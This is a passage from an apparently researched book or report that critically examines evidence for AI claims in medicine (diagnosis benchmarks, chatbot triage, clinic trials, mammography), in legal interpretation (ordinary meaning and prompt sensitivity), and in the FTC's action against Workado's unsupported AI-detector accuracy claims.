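Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the test in detail. They took 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each test went as follows:

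1. The physician or AI system read a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It asked questions or ordered tests. A language model with the full case file, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the answers. If the file didn't contain a result, o4-mini made up a plausible one.
3. It committed to a diagnosis. Another OpenAI model, o3, compared this with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as correct.

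MAI-DxO prompts an existing language model to play a panel of five doctors. For example, one ranks the possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to wasteful tests. The table shows the results, with MAI-DxO running on o3.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
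| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the physicians came from o3, which anybody could already use. Microsoft's software mainly reduced the cost of testing. The announcement also says that MAI-DxO was more accurate than physicians and spent less on tests. That is true of the version with a budget, but the version that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much on tests as the physicians did.

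The physicians worked under unusual conditions. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources. This was reasonable, since the published cases are online, but a doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, although there was no time limit. The best physician got 41% of the cases right.

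The physicians also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the main AI scores cover all 304. The AI tended to do better on those 56, so this difference did not favour it. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

A simulated patient is more cooperative than a real one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 named an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser, the simulated patient admitted swallowing it, and MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis for $795. But the admission came from a language model working from the case file, and a real patient might have denied it.

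Nori and colleagues concede most of these limits. They also acknowledge that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose that in ordinary practice one patient in 1,000 has an illness like those in the journal, and the system recognises 85% of them. If it also wrongly diagnosed such an illness in 5% of the other patients, fewer than 2% of its diagnoses of these illnesses would be correct.

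Some of the press coverage got these details wrong. Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, wrongly wrote that the system was "trained using" the licensing examination. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* was more sceptical and asked whether Microsoft had tested for rare diseases ("zebras" in doctors' slang) rather than common ones.

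The experiment is good evidence that o3 could solve difficult written cases far better than generalists working from memory. The claim that it was "four times" better than physicians is an overclaim if it refers to medical practice, and a headline about "medical superintelligence" encourages that reading. The claim was not fraud or pseudoscience. Further down the page, King and Nori mention the restrictions on the physicians and say that the system needs testing in real clinics before anyone uses it. Microsoft was also not selling the system, unlike the seller of a hospital summarising tool whose advertised accuracy led Texas to take action.

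### When members of the public ask

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier, also led a randomised study of how well ordinary people do with a medical chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

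Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the right course of action from five options, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

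The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares this with what the models told participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

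Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

Information was lost at two points. First, participants often left out necessary information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Second, participants often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

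The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the cheaper tests, exam questions and simulated patients, would have predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than the human participants did.

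The study may somewhat exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as a success if it named at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or more confusingly. All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether the people using them will also do better.

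On their research group's website, Bean and colleagues state the result more strongly, writing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The experiment supports this for naming a condition but not for deciding what to do. On that decision, the groups did equally well, and most people in each group chose wrongly.

### Triage by ChatGPT Health

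OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, soon tested it on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether somebody played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was.

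ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but recommended less urgent care than necessary in 52% of emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. It got only 35% of the non-urgent cases right, according to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Playing down the symptoms shifted the advice strongly towards less urgent care, while race and gender had no significant effect, Epocrates reports. The 960 answers are weaker evidence than answers to 960 separate cases would be, because they come from only 60 cases, and only some of those were emergencies.

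OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that it continually updates the model, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. An update can fix a fault, but it can also make an earlier good result out of date. OpenAI had also said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew (2026) notes. That disclaimer doesn't make the advice any safer, and OpenAI itself reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health for health guidance, which according to Mount Sinai included whether to seek emergency care.

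The first point has some support. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the Mount Sinai test made the chatbot choose a lettered option, although people normally get a written answer. Its replication tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, both in the restricted format and as messages a patient might write, and concluded that the format was partly responsible for the failures. The paper also notes that whoever writes a scenario has already done much of the triage by choosing which facts to include. A test with written cases can therefore understate a chatbot's ability by restricting its answers, or overstate it by selecting the facts in advance. A study with real users, like Bean's, would avoid both problems.

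### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs affordable clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. In 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, in which GPT-4o checks the clinician's notes during the visit, though the clinician still makes every decision. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red warning pops up that the clinician must acknowledge.

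*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, where about half the clinicians were randomly assigned to receive AI Consult, a decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

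In the first month, clinicians often left the tool's red warnings unresolved. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group where the software ran silently. The improvement is therefore evidence for the tool combined with coaching.

OpenAI paid for the AI Consult study and took part in the analysis, but a more basic problem is that the physicians rated the care from notes, without seeing the patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which may have made the same care look better. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

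When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference, and about 60% of patients didn't respond. Patients' behaviour didn't indicate the quality of their care either, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better care at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. Community health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The main sample was 660 visits, with 491 in the blind comparison.

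The health workers found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests, but also to order unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not help them find significantly more cases.

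The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed a third of the model's recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the useful ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a human to catch an AI's mistakes. But many of these patients were outside the health workers' normal duties, and better-trained clinicians might choose better.

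A randomised trial at Penda then measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported on 9,691 patients who saw 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

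Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. A large benefit is unlikely given these results, but a small one is still possible. According to Epocrates, detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients.

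Other results favoured the tool. Reviewers of 2,000 records again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher. The language model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red warnings to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They attributed none of the six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

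The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions in its headline and no significant difference in patient outcomes in the line below. That is a fair summary, but the Nigerian experiment is a reason to be careful about inferring better decisions from better records.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her spot a child's illness. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medication. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. She may well be right, but one case can't show how often the tool failed to help patients or led to needless tests, so her account doesn't conflict with the trial.

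### A trial that was large enough

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is an example of stronger evidence, although it tested a specialised AI system for reading X-ray images, not a language model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the full results. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard. In the other, radiologists worked with AI, which helped decide how many of them needed to read the images.

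The researchers then waited to see which women developed cancer before their next screening. These interval cancers include tumours that the radiologists missed, so they provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the images. With interval cancers counted as misses, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and AI did not increase false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

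The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports the claim that this system can save radiologists' time without making screening worse. It doesn't show that fewer women will die, since screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm.

Both the Swedish trial and the one at Penda assigned their tools at random in real care, but the Swedish trial's question was much easier to answer. Its AI had to find one clearly defined disease, and its results could be checked against the women's later diagnoses. Penda's AI Consult advises on conditions ranging from fevers to high blood pressure, so no single outcome can measure everything it might improve.

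### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators sometimes have to decide before such evidence exists. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

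Acne is a sensible place to start, because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting harm. The numbers are still small. If a physician finds no serious errors among *n* independent prescriptions, the highest error rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a physician reviews 100 patients' cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume the physician would notice every error. An error rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for acne cream but not for a drug that can kill. The reviews also don't compare these patients with similar people who saw a doctor, so even finding no errors would not show that their skin cleared up as well.

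## Asking a model what a law or contract means

A judge's reading of a contract can't be checked against later events, as a doctor's diagnosis often can. American judges usually start from a word's ordinary meaning, the sense ordinary English speakers would give it. They look for it in dictionaries and in their own feeling for the language. Some judges and scholars now propose asking a language model as well, because these models are trained on an enormous amount of everyday writing.

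### The trampoline case

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline, and a lawsuit later alleged that a child was injured on it. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word, and the insurer, United Specialty, refused to defend him. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. It could do so because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he didn't build recreational or playground equipment.

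Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about the word "landscaping". Dictionaries had not helped him much. Webster's definition covered only altering the plant cover, while Wikipedia's covered any activity that changes the visible features of a piece of land. Photographs of the trampoline made him doubt that it was landscaping, but he couldn't say why. He had a clerk ask ChatGPT, on "a lark", for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. ChatGPT's answer was that it can. The answer from Google's Bard included one definition under which it counts, another under which it doesn't, and a statement that the matter is one of opinion.

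Newsom takes the idea seriously mainly because models are trained on text ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, which reflects how people really talk. He adds that models can use context, cost little and are open to everyone, whereas courts can't poll the public in every case. He concedes that models make things up, may miss the speech of people who are rarely online, and may give today's meaning of a word in a law from 1868. He also concedes that a lawyer could reword a query until the answer suits. He came to think his second question was a mistake, because a model should help with what a word means and leave its application to the judge. He concluded with "a pretty firm 'maybe'". In a second case that year, on whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" the cashier, he ran each query ten times on three models.

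### Reading a contract by probabilities

Law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made a bolder proposal in "Generative Interpretation" (2024). Courts that read only the contract may miss what the parties meant, but hearing outside evidence takes more time and money and leaves more room for bias. Arbel and Hoffman think a model could consider the whole contract and the surrounding documents cheaply and predictably, and measure how ambiguous a clause is. They call the method "good enough for many cases", but they don't want models to replace judges, and they accept that the techniques still need validation and that nobody can really know what the parties intended.

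One of Arbel and Hoffman's examples is the Famiglios' prenuptial agreement, which measured the length of the marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife filed a petition, withdrew it, and filed another several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman asked OpenAI's davinci-003, which assigned a probability of 94.72% to "second" and 0.68% to "first" as the decisive word in its answer.

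### The reliability gap

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*) that language models are "not yet fit" for use in judges' chambers. They open with "not even wrong", the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's insult for a hopeless theory. They then identify two gaps in the case for asking models what legal texts mean. The first is reliability, meaning that the answer shouldn't change with the choice of model, the phrasing of the question or a software setting. They tested this by re-running the proponents' own examples.

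OpenAI had withdrawn davinci-003, so the Famiglio question was put to the replacement it recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This model rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second", but the result depended on the sentence around the word. In "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second", but in "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". The probability measures how well a word fits a particular sentence, not how likely a reading of the contract is to be right.

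Limiting the model to a multiple-choice answer created a different problem. The table shows which filing each model favoured and the probability it assigned to that option.

| Model | "First" listed as option A | "Second" listed as option A |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | first (91%) | second (91%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | first (96%) | second (94%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | first (100%) | second (59%) |
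| Claude 3 Opus | second (90%) | second (100%) |

Three of these models simply favoured option A. Grimmelmann and colleagues stress this pattern, but Opus, the largest of the Claude 3 models, chose the second filing in either order. GPT-4 Turbo was less sensitive to order and more sensitive to names. It immediately committed to "second" 18% of the time when Jennie filed and Mark paid, and 49% of the time when Mark filed and Jennie paid.

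The number can come from different sources. In another example, Arbel and Hoffman asked ChatGPT how likely policyholders were to expect cover for a burglary, and it wrote "90%". That figure is text the model predicted as a likely continuation of the prompt. Grimmelmann and colleagues looked at GPT-4's internal probabilities and found that it had about a 54% chance of writing "90%". A reader who sees 90% in one case and 94.72% in another could easily assume that they measure the same thing.

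The most technical re-run concerned Hurricane Katrina and whether "flood" in an insurance policy includes man-made floods. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, tend to point in similar directions when the texts have related meanings. Arbel and Hoffman measured how far various causes of flooding lay from the insurance clause, using

cosine distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

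where **u** and **v** are the two embeddings. Natural and man-made causes were mixed together in the ranking, which they took as support for the court's view that a flood can have an unnatural cause.

That calculation involves choosing where to measure the angle from and how to put ten models' distances on a common scale, and their article discussed neither choice. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried a reasonable alternative to each choice, which made four combinations in all. By their reading, one contradicted the court, one supported it, one was inconclusive, and one failed the test's quality check, which used unrelated phrases such as "tears of joy". They did not show which combination is right, and a judge would have no principled way to choose among them.

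### One insurance claim in several wordings

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, turned Snell's case into a test question. A contractor called John has insurance for his "landscaping" work and installs a trampoline for a family. Their daughter gets hurt, they sue him and win, and he claims on the policy. The model has to judge, from how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping", whether he is covered. Here are four of the nine wordings:

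| Question | Answer that means the insurer pays |
|---|---|
| Is John covered by the insurance? | yes |
| Is John *not* covered by the insurance? | no |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | yes |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | no |

A reader with a settled view will answer either "yes, no, yes, no" or "no, yes, no, yes". If a model answers yes to all four questions, two of its answers favour John and two favour the insurer.

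Even a change of tone can matter. Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo 1,000 times as he had worded them, and 1,000 times in a casual version that began "whats landscaping mean?". These are the answers on whether the trampoline counts:

| Wording | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Casual | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

If the answer is yes, the insurer pays for the injury. If it is no, the contractor has to pay, and if he can't, the family may get nothing. A "maybe" also matters, because courts in many American states read an ambiguous insurance term in the policyholder's favour. The casual wording made "no", the worst answer for the contractor, more than five times as likely. Running each query a thousand times gives each percentage to within about three points, but it doesn't remove the 35-point gap between the two wordings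 in how often the model answers "no".

The casual version also omits the phrase "ordinary meaning", so the two versions are not exactly equivalent. But someone who casually asks what a word means usually wants its ordinary meaning.

### Larger tests of phrasing

*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025), by Brandon Waldon and four colleagues, reversed models' answers to Newsom's queries with subtle edits chosen for that purpose. This shows that a lawyer could manipulate the method. It doesn't show how often an honest user would get a wrong answer, because critics can always find a wording that breaks a particular example.

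According to Purushothama and colleagues, the law professor Jonathan Choi tested more wordings by having Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's article. The relative probability of the two possible answers varied considerably with the paraphrase, across different models and different methods of converting a model's output into an answer. But some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may reflect real differences in the question.

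Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios, each presented in nine wordings with the same content. Most were fairly small models that anyone can download, and the strongest was GPT-4, from 2023. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same verdict in all nine wordings. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same verdict for every scenario, so their answers can't have depended on the facts.

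Unanimity is a harsh standard, since one of the wordings asks whether the model disagrees that John is *not* covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4 was more consistent than the headline result suggests, giving the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 scenarios. But the remaining wordings can still give a different verdict, which is a problem for a litigant whose judge happens to choose one of them.

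A follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, which Purushothama and colleagues summarise, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes of wording, though its verdicts still didn't match human readers' well. Newer models have come out since, so the older experiments are a poor guide to the stability of today's best models. But reasoning doesn't guarantee stability. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked commercial models with a reasoning step which side should win a case, the answer could change even when the model and the prompt stayed the same.

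### Whether a stable answer measures ordinary meaning

Grimmelmann and colleagues call their second gap epistemic, and it is again the problem of construct validity. They compare it to a survey that asks breakfast-cereal buyers for the temperature of the sun. Even if the survey were large and well run, it would only measure what cereal buyers think.

Newsom's argument from the training data doesn't close this gap. Training on a great deal of ordinary English may explain why a model's answers *could* reflect what ordinary speakers mean, but only a test can show that a particular answer does. Training on human feedback also makes chatbots' answers diverge from the raw record of usage. Purushothama and colleagues add that a model asked for a definition probably draws more on what people have written *about* the word, in dictionaries and language forums, than on how they use it. If so, ChatGPT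 may have given Newsom a paraphrase of the kind of source he had just found unhelpful.

Another lawyer, Adam Unikowsky, judged a model by its decisions in whole cases. Claude agreed with the US Supreme Court in 27 of 37 cases (73%), and Unikowsky wrote that he often found Claude more persuasive than the court. If he is right, the court's decisions can't also be treated as the correct answers when scoring Claude. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) used the Ninth Circuit as the benchmark, and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the court in four of eight cases on whether a legal text was ambiguous. With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

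Ordinary readers are a better benchmark, since the rule is about their understanding. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during oral argument that the most useful method would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Three studies have compared models with surveys of this kind:

- Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with a survey of 2,800 English speakers about terms in statutes. Three of their four ways of asking the model gave significantly different results from the survey.
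- Purushothama and colleagues had answers from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each scenario. With the best wording, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the claim was covered (R² = 0.60). They predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The researchers had used the human answers to choose the cut-off, which favours the model.
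- Martínez used disputes that American courts had already decided. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of them, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority.

Some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and people may come from how the question was worded. In one of the 138 scenarios, an artist fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, while only 17% of people did. But the prompt had told GPT-4 to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bath is one. The human readers may have rejected cover because paint isn't water.

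Catanzaro argues in *The Dead Law Theory* that all this testing is beside the point, because a language model manipulates symbols without access to their meaning. Using one to interpret law is, on this view, a category error that better technology can't fix. If the question is only how most people would read a word, the objection would also rule out opinion polls, which don't understand language but can still answer that question. The objection is stronger against letting a model decide a case, because a judge owes the losing side the actual reasons for the decision, and a persuasive opinion from a chatbot doesn't show that anyone reasoned that way. Catanzaro also criticises judges who treat meaning as a fact about past usage. They have already moved from dictionaries to databases of texts, so they have little ground for refusing an algorithm that measures usage.

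### Are dictionaries and judges any steadier?

Newsom's best reply to the critics is that courts already tolerate the same problems with dictionaries. Judges choose among dictionaries, seldom explain the choice, and know little about how editors wrote the entries. A cynic would say they choose whichever definition supports the result they want. Newsom's own search supports his reply, since Webster's definition seems to exclude the trampoline and Wikipedia's seems to include it.

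Comparing models with people is fair, and the critics mostly haven't done it. Purushothama and colleagues didn't test the nine wordings on people, so they can't show that people would have been more consistent. They argue that an error in one case in six defeats the purpose of an interpretive tool, but this depends on how often judges are wrong about what ordinary readers think. Martínez did compare judges, lawyers and laypeople, and concluded that under controlled conditions models can track the lay consensus at least as well as the court. If that holds up, a judge who wants to know how the public reads a clause has some reason to consult a model.

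Dictionaries are easier for the other side to check. Both parties can open the same edition of Webster's, find the definition that the judge passed over, and quote it on appeal. A query can be worded in practically endless ways, and a judge who publishes one prompt and its answer doesn't show what answers other wordings would have produced. After davinci-003 became unavailable, nobody could repeat the original Famiglio query. Newsom's advice to vary the prompts, use several models and report the whole range of answers would help, though models can agree for a bad reason, as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet did in favouring option A.

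A model's errors can also spread further than a judge's. One judge's odd idea of what "landscaping" means affects that judge's cases, and colleagues who disagree can overrule it. If every court consulted the same model, its errors would affect all of them, including the courts that hear appeals.

The reply shows that a model need not be perfectly stable, but not that "Generative Interpretation" was right to call the method good enough. Showing that would require comparing the current model with judges on the same disputes, using the exact procedure a court would follow.

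### Proposed Rule 707

US courts already require something similar of expert witnesses, whose testimony must be "the product of reliable principles and methods" under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for public comment, which would extend the test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The party would have to show that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. Rule 707 is not in force and, under the usual rulemaking timetable, could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

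Under such a rule, a party offering a chatbot's reading of "landscaping" would need to produce results from several wordings and repeated runs, and evidence that the same procedure matches human readers on similar clauses. The GPT-3.5 results above would fail on stability. GPT-5 with reasoning might be stable enough, but it would still have trouble matching human readers.

However, the draft would probably not stop a judge from privately asking a chatbot what a statute means, because it covers evidence from the parties, and courts treat a statute's meaning as a question of law. Scher argues that existing ethics rules might prevent this, because relying on a chatbot may count as an improper *ex parte* communication, meaning one that a judge has about a case without the parties. Newsom disclosed his queries and the answers in full, but only with the decision, which was too late for either side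 to respond with a differently worded question.

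## Advertised accuracy that was not supported

The draft Rule 707 would make a party show that a machine's output is reliable before a court considers it. US advertising law already has a similar rule, called substantiation, which requires sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this rule under a law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

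The FTC's August 2025 order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* defines the evidence a seller needs. This can be tests, research or other work based on professional expertise, but qualified people must have done it objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The seller must consider all the relevant evidence, so one favourable study isn't enough if better ones contradict it. The seller must also have the evidence when it first makes the claim, so a later successful test doesn't excuse the earlier advertisement.

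European rules put a similar burden on sellers. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, courts and regulators can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the seller doesn't produce it. The UK's advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim.

If a company advertises a detector as 98% accurate without an adequate test, the claim is unsupported, even if the detector later turns out to be that accurate. The claim is false if the detector is less accurate. It is fraud only if the company also deceived its customers deliberately, for gain. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that an advertisement was deceptive, so a seller who believes a claim can still break the law by making it.

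### Workado's detector of AI-written text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its software could determine with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. It said the software had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and could identify text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. From September 2023, unlimited use cost $49 a month.

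According to the FTC's complaint, the model behind Workado's product was built by students in Norway for an undergraduate thesis and published online as the "RoBERTa-academic-detector". The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published separate test results for academic and non-academic text. Workado used the academic result to advertise the detector for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and ran no tests of its own. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

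The training text matters because the detector, like the lie classifiers trained on hotel reviews, learned whatever differences separated its two sets of examples. Human and ChatGPT abstracts might differ in how they summarise a method or qualify a finding. A blog post about garden furniture does neither, so those differences would not help the detector classify it. Claude and Bard may also write differently from ChatGPT, the only AI whose writing the students used.

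The FTC's announcement of the case in April 2025 gave the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content as 53%. According to the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, not its overall accuracy. If the students tested equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both published figures come from the same test, the share of human texts that the model correctly cleared was

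2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%.

The complaint compares the detector to a coin toss. That is fair for a marketer who only wants to know whether the detector will catch AI-written copy. But a coin would also flag half of all human writing, so the comparison made the detector look worse than the evidence showed. Even so, the 98.3% claim had no support for the texts that customers submitted.

### What a flag means for an accused student

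Workado sold mainly to marketers and writers, but its advertisements also warned that text detected as AI-written could affect how professors grade essays. The table compares the advertised accuracy with the estimate above for a hypothetical university that checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI.

| Accuracy on AI-written / human-written essays | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that a student wrote |
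|---|---|---|---|
| 98.3% / 98.3% (as advertised) | 98 | 15 | 13% |
| 53.2% / 95.8% (estimated for non-academic text) | 53 | 38 | 42% |

In the second row, the detector misses nearly half the cheating, and about four in ten of the students it flags are innocent. These numbers are only an illustration, because the detector might do better or worse on student essays than on research abstracts or blog posts.

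The errors would probably fall more often on honest students with a stiff style, because Workado advertised on its website that the detector would "flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". Unlike a student accused of plagiarism, a student flagged by a detector has no supposed source to compare with the essay. Drafts and a document's editing history are better evidence of who wrote it than a detector's flag. Workado also advertised a paid version that could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content", so a dishonest student could have bought a way around the detector from the same company.

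The FTC's order forbids Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has adequate evidence. The company must also keep records of its tests, including why the test data suits the way customers will use the product and what it did to keep training data out of the test. The order doesn't include a fine. The FTC approved it by 3 votes to 0.

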